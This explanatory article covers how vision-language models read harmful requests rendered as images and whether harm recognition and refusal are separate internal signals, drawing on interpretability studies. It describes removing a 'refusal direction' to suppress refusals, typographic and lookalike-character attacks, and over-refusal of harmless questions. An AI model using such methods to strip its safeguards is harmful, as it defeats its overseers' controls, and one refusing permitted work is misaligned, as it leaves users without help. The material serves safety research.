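# How vision-language models read harmful text in images and decide whether to refuse it

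## How an image becomes part of a prompt, and how researchers look inside

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. People use these models to describe photographs, transcribe scanned pages and operate software from screenshots. Developers train most of them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence. These requests can be typed or can appear as words inside an image, called rendered text. The model has to recover rendered text from the pixels before its meaning can affect the reply.

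Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, rendered 472 harmful requests as black text on white 512-by-512-pixel images. They sent each image to ten models with the same typed message, which mentioned no harm and asked only for the steps of the activity in the image. Gemma-4-31B, a model whose weights Google DeepMind has published, refused 99.5% of the time, and the other nine refused between 61.7% and 100% of the time.

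Li and colleagues did not ask for transcriptions, but a second result strongly suggests that Gemma read the words. When they typed an unrelated harmless question instead, Gemma refused 4.9% of the time if the accompanying image was a blank white square, and 32.1% of the time if it was an otherwise identical square with a harmful request written on it.

A refusal like Gemma's comes at the end of several steps that can fail separately. Reading means recovering the words from the image. Harm recognition is an internal signal that the request or content is harmful, regardless of how the model responds. Refusal is a reply that withholds the requested help. The refusal signal is the internal activity that makes such a reply more likely, and researchers try to measure it separately from harm recognition.

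### From pixels to the first word of the reply

A vision-language model receives the text in an image as vectors computed from pixels, not as characters. Preprocessing cuts the image into small square patches, and a vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it. A projector then converts these vectors to the size the language model uses, and the results are called visual tokens. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL sit in the model's context just as the vectors for typed words do.

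Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) works through a small example. Resizing produces an image of two by four blocks, each 48 pixels square. Every block holds nine patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the encoder processes 72 patches. Pooling merges the nine vectors of each block into one, and the language model receives eight visual tokens. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and a budget of $N$ visual tokens, the resizing rule multiplies both sides by

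$$f = \sqrt{\frac{N \cdot 48^2}{H \cdot W}}$$

and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. Applied to a 512-pixel square with a budget of 280, the rule gives $f \approx 1.57$ and sides of 803 pixels, which round down to 768. The page becomes 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens. The largest budget, 1,120, would give it 1,089. The budget matters for reading: the 31B model scores 92.0 on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about text-heavy graphics, at the largest budget and 82.8 at 280.

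Models differ in how they turn an image into visual tokens. Gemma 3 takes a fixed 896 × 896 image, cuts it into 4,096 patches and pools those into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a small network that compresses each 2 × 2 group of encoder vectors into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so image information also enters after the input stage.

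A typed word enters the language model as the same vector, or short run of vectors, every time. A word rendered in an image is spread over several patches, whose vectors change with font, size and position, and the model has to assemble the word from them. Researchers have to measure whether the assembled word then produces the same internal activity as the typed one.

Visual tokens and text tokens form one sequence. In the notation of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), with $\tilde v$ for visual and $t$ for text tokens, it is

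$$X = [\tilde v_1, \dots, \tilde v_m,\; t_1, \dots, t_n].$$

The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most current models, and every layer handles both kinds of token. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for the token $x_t$ at layer $l$ as

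$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t).$$

The attention term brings in information from tokens up to and including position $t$. The MLP term, a small feed-forward network, transforms the token's state without using other tokens. A visual token that comes before the typed question therefore cannot carry any information about that question. If a model combines information from the picture and the question, it must do so at later tokens.

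Chat software adds some of those later tokens itself. It wraps each message in a template, which usually includes a marker that closes the user's message and another that opens the model's turn. These template tokens have no content of their own, but they affect whether models refuse. Zhao and colleagues gave three text-only models the same harmful requests with and without the template tokens that follow the request. Without them, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3%, Llama 3's from 96.0% to 58.9% and Qwen2's from 98.0% to 81.3%. The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, so the rates alone do not show what happens inside the models. The drops gave them a reason to compare hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

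From the hidden state at the final position the model computes a probability for every possible next token. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding redundant visual tokens, gives the general form: the model processes image and text in a single pass and then produces the reply $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ token by token, with

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

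where $F^v$ and $F^t$ are the visual and text tokens. Each token of the reply conditions the ones after it, and trained refusals tend to open with a few fixed phrases. Li and colleagues therefore measure the tendency to refuse before the model has written anything. Their first-token refusal score adds up the probabilities of all tokens that open one of 17 stock refusals. If a model gave 0.5 to "I", 0.2 to "Sorry" and the rest to other words, and both were on the list, the score would be 0.7. It is a proxy, since "I" can also open an offer of help. It is also harder to interpret for models that write out their reasoning first, because the first token then opens the reasoning and not the answer.

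### Encoders added later, and training on both from the start

Most vision-language models connect an already trained language model to a separately trained vision encoder, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). This design is usually called late fusion, and Li and colleagues call the resulting models "adapted". Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, first trained the network that connects the two parts on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion more tokens, mixing image data with plain text so that the language model would keep its abilities.

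A natively multimodal model learns from both text and images from the start. It may have no separate image encoder. Gemma 4's 12B version, for example, projects raw 48 × 48-pixel patches into the language model through a single matrix of 35 million parameters. The 31B version uses an encoder of 550 million parameters, but Li and colleagues still count it as natively multimodal.

There is some evidence that joint training makes better models in general. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the approaches at matched training compute, and the models that merged image and text from the first layer had lower prediction error throughout, by a margin that shrank with scale. Li and colleagues' results do not show that joint training also carries refusals over to images more evenly. Under the neutral message, their six adapted models refused 72.3% to 97.6% of rendered requests,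 and their four native models refused 61.7% to 100%. The ten models also differ in size, maker and safety training, so this comparison cannot settle whether joint training helps, but the type of architecture plainly does not predict the refusal rate on its own.

### Where refusals come from, and what a refusal rate hides

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers then train it further, rewarding it for helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. For many vision-language models, most of this training used typed text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes such models as inheriting their safety behaviour from the underlying language model, through training that does not cover visual input. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes a severe loss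 of safety when developers pair a safety-trained language model with an encoder. Newer models vary in how far this holds. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 for policy violations with both text and image input and reports very few on either.

Text-only safety training can affect how a model handles images because image and text tokens pass through the same layers. If a request shown in an image produces hidden states similar to those for the same request typed out, the model can treat it as it learned to treat the typed one. A refusal rate is a poor test of this hypothesis because different internal processes can produce the same rate.

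Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every reply and told it to count generic non-answers as refusals, so a model that failed to read the square and replied vaguely would score the same as one that read it, recognised the harm and declined. They also used only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused in typed form, 472 in all, so the rates would probably be lower for borderline requests.

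Models can also refuse for the wrong reason when the image is an ordinary photograph. *SAVeS* (2026) tests two models on a scene with laundry pods. Qwen3-VL-32B refuses because of the hazard in the picture. LLaVA-HF-13B also refuses, but over a hazard that does not match the scene, and a table of refusal rates would count both refusals as successes.

Compliance is just as ambiguous. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) put models in control of robot arms. One model, Fable, read the labels on Clorox and ammonia bottles in 21 of 22 pouring trials and attempted the task in 18 of those 21, so a failure to read the labels doesn't explain those attempts. In a separate task with a burner, models complied in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models name these hazards when asked in text. The transcripts suggest that the models didn't recognize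 the harm in the burner task, but a transcript only shows what a model wrote, and the hidden states could have contained a signal of harm that never appeared in the text.

Researchers cannot tell from a refusal rate alone whether a model refused because it recognised the harm or refused without recognising it. They also cannot tell whether a model that helped had missed the harm or recognised it and helped anyway. To distinguish these cases, they need a measure of recognition that does not depend on whether the model refused.

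### Probes, directions and interventions

Most of these measures come from hidden states, which researchers can read only if they have the model's weights. Nearly all the internal evidence is therefore about open-weight models, and researchers studying closed models can examine only their replies.

We can work through the tools by hand if we pretend that hidden states have two coordinates instead of thousands. Suppose that at one layer and one token position, two harmful requests produce the states (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 1).

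A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden state:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

With weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -3.9$, the probe scores the harmful requests 0.87 and 0.96 and the harmless ones 0.04 and 0.13, separating the two groups perfectly.

A direction is a vector in the same space along which a property varies, and the commonest way to find one is to subtract averages:

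$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

Here the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. For any new state $h$, the product $h \cdot v$ measures how far it lies along this direction. The direction's meaning depends on how the examples were sorted. *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of video models, sorts them by whether the model refused, which gives a refusal direction like those researchers had earlier found in text-only models. Zhao and colleagues compute one direction from harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request, and another from refused and accepted requests at the last template token. To compare two directions $a$ and $b$, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which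 is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Steering adds a direction to hidden states while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the average harmless state moves from (1, 1) to (4, 5), which is the average harmful state. If the model then refuses harmless requests, its later layers respond to the direction of that shift.

Removing a direction, one form of ablation, subtracts whatever part of the state lies along it:

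$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v \quad \text{for a unit vector } v.$$

For (3, 5), the product $h \cdot v$ is 5.8, and the state becomes (−0.48, 0.36). The harmless state (0, 1) moves to the same point. The other harmful and harmless states both move to (0.8, −0.6). After the removal, no probe of any kind could tell harmful from harmless in this example. Real hidden states seldom coincide this exactly, and Li and colleagues extend the formula to subtract up to several hundred directions at once.

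Activation patching replaces part of the internal state in one run with the value it takes in another run, and leaves the rest alone. Li and colleagues patch single neurons, meaning single coordinates of the activity inside a layer. For neuron $n$ they substitute its average activation over a set of safe queries, $\hat a_n$, and record the drop in the first-token refusal score:

$$\Delta P_n = P_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{patch}}.$$

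In the toy model, the later layers turn the state into a refusal probability using the same formula as the probe. The average harmful state, (4, 5), gives a probability of 0.92. Patching the first coordinate to its harmless average changes the state to (1, 5) and lowers the probability to 0.67. Patching the second instead changes the state to (4, 1) and lowers the probability to 0.33, so the second coordinate matters more for refusal. Li and colleagues use an average rather than zero because a zero can push the model into a state it never enters in normal use, and the resulting disruption may be unrelated to safety.

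A successful probe proves that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can recover information about harm, but not that the model uses that information. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests may also be detecting words about weapons rather than harm itself. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by labelling examples according to the model's reply, but most of the neurons their probes flagged still failed the causal test. They patched up to 500 of the highest-ranked neurons in each round, and in the first round on typed requests, between 34 and 76 per model passed.

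Intervening on part of a model can show that the model uses that part for a behaviour, provided that the change in behaviour is specific. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing 500 directions cut refusals by 27 percentage points, but it also multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, nearly twelvefold. A model this damaged refuses less because it does everything less well. To guard against this, researchers repeat the intervention with random directions or unrelated neurons and check the model's general ability. The way of counting refusals matters too. When Li and colleagues silenced one set of neurons in Gemma-4-31B, most of the effect was on wording. Refusals on a typed test set fell by 23.5 points when counted by a search for stock phrases, but by 2.0 points when counted by the GPT-4o judge.

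An intervention that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that works, because language models can partly compensate for it. When one neuron is switched off, others that had been idle can take over its role. Li and colleagues therefore searched each model up to three times, switching off the neurons they had already found before each new search, and the later searches found more neurons.

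## Reading the text, and telling a failure to read from a refusal

In the models described above, the encoder and the language model learn to read during training, with no separate program for recognising text. Researchers have looked inside both for the parts that read, and most of this work concerns attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, each with its own way of weighting tokens. When a head updates a token, it distributes weights that add up to 1 across the tokens available to it, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight.

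### How written words reach an encoder's summary of an image

CLIP is a family of image encoders that learn by matching images with captions. Besides its patch vectors, a CLIP encoder has a vector called the CLS token, which combines information from the patches into a summary of the whole image. Writing in the picture can dominate this summary. If someone writes "teapot" across a photograph of a dog, a classifier built on CLIP may label the photograph "teapot".

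Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used this weakness in *Dyslexify* to find where text enters the summary. They used photographs of 100 kinds of object and wrote the name of a wrong object at a random place on each. At every layer they trained one linear probe on the CLS token to predict the object and another to predict the written word. The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved steeply in the second half of the encoder and ended above 99% accuracy in every model.

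They then scored each head by how much of the attention it pays to patches goes to patches with writing on them. For a single image, with $A_t$ the attention from the CLS token to patch $t$, the score is

$$T = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t}{\sum_{t} A_t}.$$

Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the CLS token and gives four patches 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. If the text covers the last two patches, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Hufe and colleagues added up these scores over 10,000 photographs with text placed along the bottom edge. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the encoder, and the word probe's steep rise began only after their layers.

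A head can attend to text without passing on any information about it, so the researchers also tested the effect of silencing heads. They went down the ranking and stopped a head from writing to the CLS token whenever this improved accuracy on the mislabelled photographs, as long as accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one percentage point. They silenced at most 10.1% of a model's heads. In ViT-G, one of the larger models, this raised accuracy on mislabelled photographs from 46.7% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 83.2% to 82.6%. Silencing the selected heads also raised accuracy on photographs with real written labels, by up to 31 points.

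In a second intervention, Hufe and colleagues shifted the same heads' attention from the patches to the CLS token itself, which reduced the written word's influence on the answer. Shifting it back increased that influence. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to do something similar without intervention. It attends more to patches when the image contains text, and the ordinary photographs that also triggered this response contained watermarks and copyright tags.

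This is good evidence about the summary vector, but many vision-language models also pass the patch vectors to the language model. Hufe and colleagues left those untouched, so text could still reach the language model through them. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes a way to estimate whether each head in a CLIP encoder attends to the meaning of written words or to what the picture shows, and to adjust the heads that attend more to words. When the researchers made such adjustments in the encoders of several vision-language models, the models were substantially more accurate at answering questions about images with irrelevant text on them. So components that carry words in the encoder also affect the language model's output.

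In both studies, writing is a distraction from an object. A page of rendered text has no object, so a model that ignores the writing has nothing else to interpret. A single summary vector also needs far less information to distinguish 100 category names than to represent a paragraph. To read longer text, the language model has to use the individual visual tokens.

### How the language model picks words out of the visual tokens

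Text-only language models contain retrieval heads, which find the relevant passage in a long prompt and copy it into the answer. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading from images depends on the same heads. They rendered long documents as sets of 2 to 12 images, hid a passkey or a sentence in them and asked the model for it. They scored each head by the share of the answer's tokens for which the head's strongest attention, as the model wrote the token, fell on an image patch that showed part of the answer. They called a head an OCR head, after optical character recognition, if it scored above 0.1 on average and in at least a tenth of 1,200 trials.

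They then masked heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and tested how well it answered questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) and about typed text (Natural Questions). The scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Heads masked | Scanned documents | Typed text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| Top 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Top 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |

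Masking OCR heads hurt reading from images but hardly affected performance on typed text. Masking retrieval heads hurt both, but it hurt performance on typed text more. The difference on images was clearer in InternVL2-8B, where masking 20 OCR heads lowered the scanned-document score from 39.1 to 24.2, while masking 20 retrieval heads lowered it only to 38.2. Baek and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of head are distinct.

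Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, ranked the attention heads by how well their attention tracked the text being written, and compared this ranking with one from a retrieval task that used typed text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 of the top 20 heads for transcribing running text were also among the top 20 for the retrieval task. The overlap was 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. Removing the 20 best retrieval heads raised the error rate on running text from 0.11 to 0.62. Removing the 20 best heads for reading running text cut recall on the retrieval task from 0.91 to 0.36.

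I think the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Baek and colleagues measured overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, which gave 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B. But reading from images involved 91% more heads on average than typed retrieval did. At those sizes, the measure could not exceed about 0.52 even if every retrieval head were also an OCR head. Baek and colleagues also used a looser scoring rule, which credited a head for attending anywhere in the answer, while Huangfu and colleagues required it to attend to the text the model was writing at that moment. These differences less easily explain the low overlap of 0.133 in InternVL2-8B, so models probably differ in how much the two sets overlap.

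It may also differ by type of text. In the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, Huangfu and colleagues had to remove 27 heads to see any effect on typed retrieval. Removing the heads for tables then cut recall from 1.00 to 0.41, and removing those for formulas cut it to 0.34, but removing those for running text cut it only to 0.97. Rendered requests are usually running text, for which the evidence of a shared mechanism is weakest in this model.

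Huangfu and colleagues also tested what information the shared heads carry, using pairs of images that differed in one character. When the model reached that character while transcribing the first image, they kept each head's attention pattern but replaced the information it picked up with that from the second image. For running text, this multiplied the odds of the second image's character over the first's by about 88, compared with about 2 for random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore carry the character's identity as well as its location.

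All of these scores detect a head only while the model is copying out text from the image. A refusal repeats little or none of the request, so the experiments don't show how the meaning of a rendered request affects the first word of a refusal. Silencing the reading heads while a model responds to rendered and typed versions of the same harmful request would test this directly.

### Four outcomes behind two labels

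A model may look safe only because it cannot read a harmful request. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) found in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* that making degraded text readable to models turned some reading failures into refusals and others into compliance.

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) captures part of this difference by judging separately whether a reply shows awareness of the hazard and whether it withholds the requested help. Suppose an image contains a written request for a way to secretly read a partner's private messages, and the typed message is only "Can you help with this?" The table gives an invented reply for each outcome.

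| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised** | Genuine refusal: "I can't help with this. Reading someone's messages without their consent violates their privacy." | Informed compliance: "This is probably illegal without your partner's consent, but here is how to do it…" |
| **Missed** | Blind refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Deflection: "Sure! The image shows a short paragraph in black type on a white background." |

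Lee and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-32B to judge recognition and refusal in two independent calls, each given the image, the request and the reply. The recognition judge checks for any sign that the reply names, describes, alludes to or warns about the specific risk, even if the reply goes on to help. It also receives a human-written description of the hazard if there is one; otherwise it must infer the hazard from the image and the request. The refusal judge checks only whether the reply provides the substance of what the user wanted, regardless of whether it shows awareness of the risk. An answer still counts as one if it includes caveats or addresses only the innocent reading of an ambiguous request.

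For openly harmful requests, Lee and colleagues count only genuine refusals as safe, to exclude models so damaged by an intervention that they decline without understanding anything. They also discard malformed replies before scoring, because a safety judge tends to mark gibberish as unsafe even though it helps nobody.

The scheme also has limitations. "Recognised" here describes the wording of a reply, whereas harm recognition has so far meant a signal inside the model. A model with a strong internal signal of harm and a habit of short, stock refusals would always be placed in the blind-refusal cell. Deflection includes both harmless descriptions of the page and full sets of harmful instructions that never mention a risk. Neither judge checks whether the model could read the text. A model that could not read it could end up in either of the bottom cells, so a test of rendered text also needs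 a separate request to transcribe the page.

The audit's results from inside the models also give reason to doubt that recognizing harm causes a model to refuse. Lee and colleagues found internal signals that identified harmful combinations of image and text almost perfectly but had little effect on whether the model refused.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) labels each reply as either refusing or complying, but acknowledges that finer schemes distinguish direct refusals, soft refusals, and refusals that still give useful help. Some also have a category for reframing, in which a model answers but changes the terms of the question. A two-way label may miss a model's shift from answering to reframing.

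### Refusing because the image does not contain the answer

A model can also have a good reason to decline that is unrelated to harm. If a user asks what colour a man's hat is and the man has no hat, the best reply says so. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, using 900 harmless questions about 176 images. The questions rested on false premises, needed missing context, asked for subjective judgements or described things too vaguely. A language model sorted the replies into four groups: an attempted answer, a refusal for lack of evidence, a refusal on safety grounds, or a generic refusal with no clear reason.

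Without extra instructions, InternVL3-2B refused 13.9% of the questions, InternVL3-8B 26.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 34.7%. None of these refusals cited safety. Although the questions were chosen for their lack of evidence, between 29% and 38% of the refusals gave no clear reason, so they didn't show whether the model had noticed the missing evidence.

Suresh and colleagues then added an instruction to refuse unsafe, harmful or illegal requests and to answer benign ones normally. Since every question was benign, a model that followed the instruction exactly should not have refused more often. The change in the refusal rate ranged from a 2.3-percentage-point fall to a 13.2-point rise, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. In three of the six comparisons, the confidence interval for the change included zero.

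The largest rise in refusals was in InternVL3-2B, from 125 to 244 when the safety instruction came before the question. Only 12 of the 244 refusals cited safety, while 144 cited missing evidence and 88 gave no clear reason. Across all models and placements, refusals that cited safety never exceeded 2.4% of replies. The instruction plausibly made the model more likely to refuse for any reason, including when it could not answer the question. Some of the added refusals were therefore better replies than the answers they replaced. The result shows that the reason a model states may differ from what prompted the refusal. It doesn't show that the instruction would make models refuse harmless questions that they can answer.

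A small change in the overall refusal rate can also hide larger changes in both directions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same instruction in the same place lowered the refusal rate by only 1.6 points, because 7.9% of the questions went from refused to answered while 6.3% went from answered to refused.

Training had a much larger effect. After supervised fine-tuning on similar questions, the three models refused 88% to 95% of the test questions with no instruction. Many replies were muddled, and in the worst case 28% combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. The fine-tuned models did not refuse any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything.

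Those results all come from the models' replies. Suresh and colleagues also computed a direction inside each model from the questions it had refused and those it had answered. Steering along this direction raised refusal rates by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points across all models and instructions. In the two conditions where they ran controls, it raised refusals more than random directions or directions computed from shuffled labels did. But at most 1.1% of questions went from being answered to being refused on safety grounds. The steered models still described images when asked.

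The direction that produces these refusals may differ from the one behind refusals of harmful requests. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compared the two more directly in 11 text-only models. The direction that marked a problem as impossible had an average cosine of 0.087 with the direction for safety refusals, so the two were nearly perpendicular. The models also rarely used standard refusal language on impossible problems, even when their hidden states marked them as invalid. If this carries over to images, "I can't tell from this picture" and "I can't help with that" have largely separate internal origins, though a search for "I can't" would count them together.

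### Why a test needs harmless requests in the same format

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in some unusual format. It may have recognised the harm, or it may refuse anything that looks like that. Only harmless requests in the same format can tell these apart. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, demonstrated the problem with typed text in which lookalike characters replaced ordinary letters. They gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and calculated what they call the harm gap:

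$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}},$$

where $r$ is the share of requests refused.

In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With the altered characters, it refused 99% of both. With the same characters, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, a gap of 61 points. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama slightly ahead, although Llama's refusals no longer depended on what the user asked.

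Llama could read most of the altered text. All four models decoded between 88% and 98% of it when asked to. In a second character set, Mistral-7B refused every request, harmful or harmless, and could decode none of the text. A score based on harmful requests would rate both models as almost perfectly safe, Llama because it refused readable text indiscriminately and Mistral-7B because it could not read the text.

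The wording around a request can also cause blanket refusal. Tests of this type usually tell the model that the text is encoded and ask the model to work with that text. Zhang and colleagues put unaltered requests inside the same wording and found that, for two of the four models, the wording rather than the characters had caused the loss in the harm gap. In a test with images, the harmless version should therefore have the same typed message, and the same font, layout and image size, as the harmful version.

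The same risk appears when developers train vision-language models to be safer. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SIUO, a set of image and text pairs that are harmless separately but hazardous together. A version trained with an elaborate reinforcement-learning method gave safe replies 61.1% of the time, up from 26.3% before training, but it also refused 42.3% of harmless questions from another benchmark. A version fine-tuned on 1,400 examples gave safe replies 69.5% of the time and refused 7.0% of the harmless questions. These refusal rates are upper bounds, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and their list includes words such as "self-care" that can appear in helpful answers. Because the harmless questions didn't come from SIUO, the rates are also better evidence of a general tendency to refuse than of a reaction to SIUO's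 format.

The experiment described earlier also lacks such a control. In it, Gemma-4-31B refused an unrelated typed question more often when the white square beside it had a harmful request written on it. The comparison shows that the writing affected refusals, but not whether its harmful content did. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the harmful square with one that carried a harmless request of similar length in the same font.

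## Whether recognising harm and refusing are one signal or two

The same internal activity in a model might both mark a request as harmful and make the model decline it. Every refusal would then be a sign that the model had recognised harm, and a model that answered a harmful request would have failed to recognise the harm. Alternatively, there could be at least two signals, where harm recognition normally contributes to the refusal signal but either can occur without the other. Researchers have tested this mostly with typed requests and text-only models.

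### One direction, then several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a small validation set while changing little else.

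Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. General damage to the models does not explain the drop in refusals, because scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which the largest model in each family scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points lower.

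One direction was enough to control refusal, but it was unclear what that direction represented. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the subtraction could have picked up harm, refusal or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger". When they added the direction to Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model start a refusal, which the model then justified.

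*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats the procedure and reports a similar effect, with refusals of harmful requests falling from 68% to 20% when the direction was removed. It also reports that harmless requests the model had wrongly refused overlap along this direction with requests it had answered. If the direction tracked refusal alone, they should lie with the other refused requests, so in this case it looks more like a direction for harm.

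Other researchers questioned whether there is only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They found whole regions in which every direction controlled refusal. Each region is a cone, the set of all mixtures

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

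of $N$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, leaving out the zero vector. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, for instance, (0.6, 0.8) belongs to the cone and (0.6, −0.8) does not. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers are not linear, so the other can change there. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition: removing either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer they examined. Several refusal directions still met it. A low cosine similarity between a harm direction and a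 refusal direction is thus only weak evidence that the two work independently.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile accounts of refusal as a single direction with accounts of it as many. They computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited policy or asked for missing details.

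Removing the direction for safety refusals had a more selective effect. Safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were vague, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The single direction therefore controls safety refusals well but is not the only source of refusal. All of these directions come from sorting prompts by whether a model refuses them or should refuse them. Separating the recognition of harm from refusal requires harmful prompts that a model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

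### Comparing the end of the request with the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues used such prompts with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They began by leaving out the template tokens after the request, and the models refused less often. The last token of the request and the last template token can both draw on the whole request, so the drop suggests that some of the activity behind refusal arises at the template tokens.

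To find out what the hidden states at the two positions encode, Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. Many of the answered harmful requests came from Sorry-Bench, a broad set of unsafe requests. The refused harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "sever my employment with a company".

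At each layer and position, they computed two centres from the requests that the model had handled correctly. One is the average hidden state of refused harmful requests, $\mu_{RH}$, and the other is that of answered harmless requests, $\mu_{AH}$. The score of a new hidden state $h$ is a difference of cosines:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH}).$$

A positive score means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The table shows where the mistakes fell on average.

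| Mistake | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Hidden states grouped mainly by harm at the end of the request, whether or not the model went on to refuse, and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens. Only at the last token of the request were both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones grouped by harm in all three models.

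They then gave every request two scores by averaging over the model's $L$ layers. The harm score uses the last token of the request:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}) \right].$$

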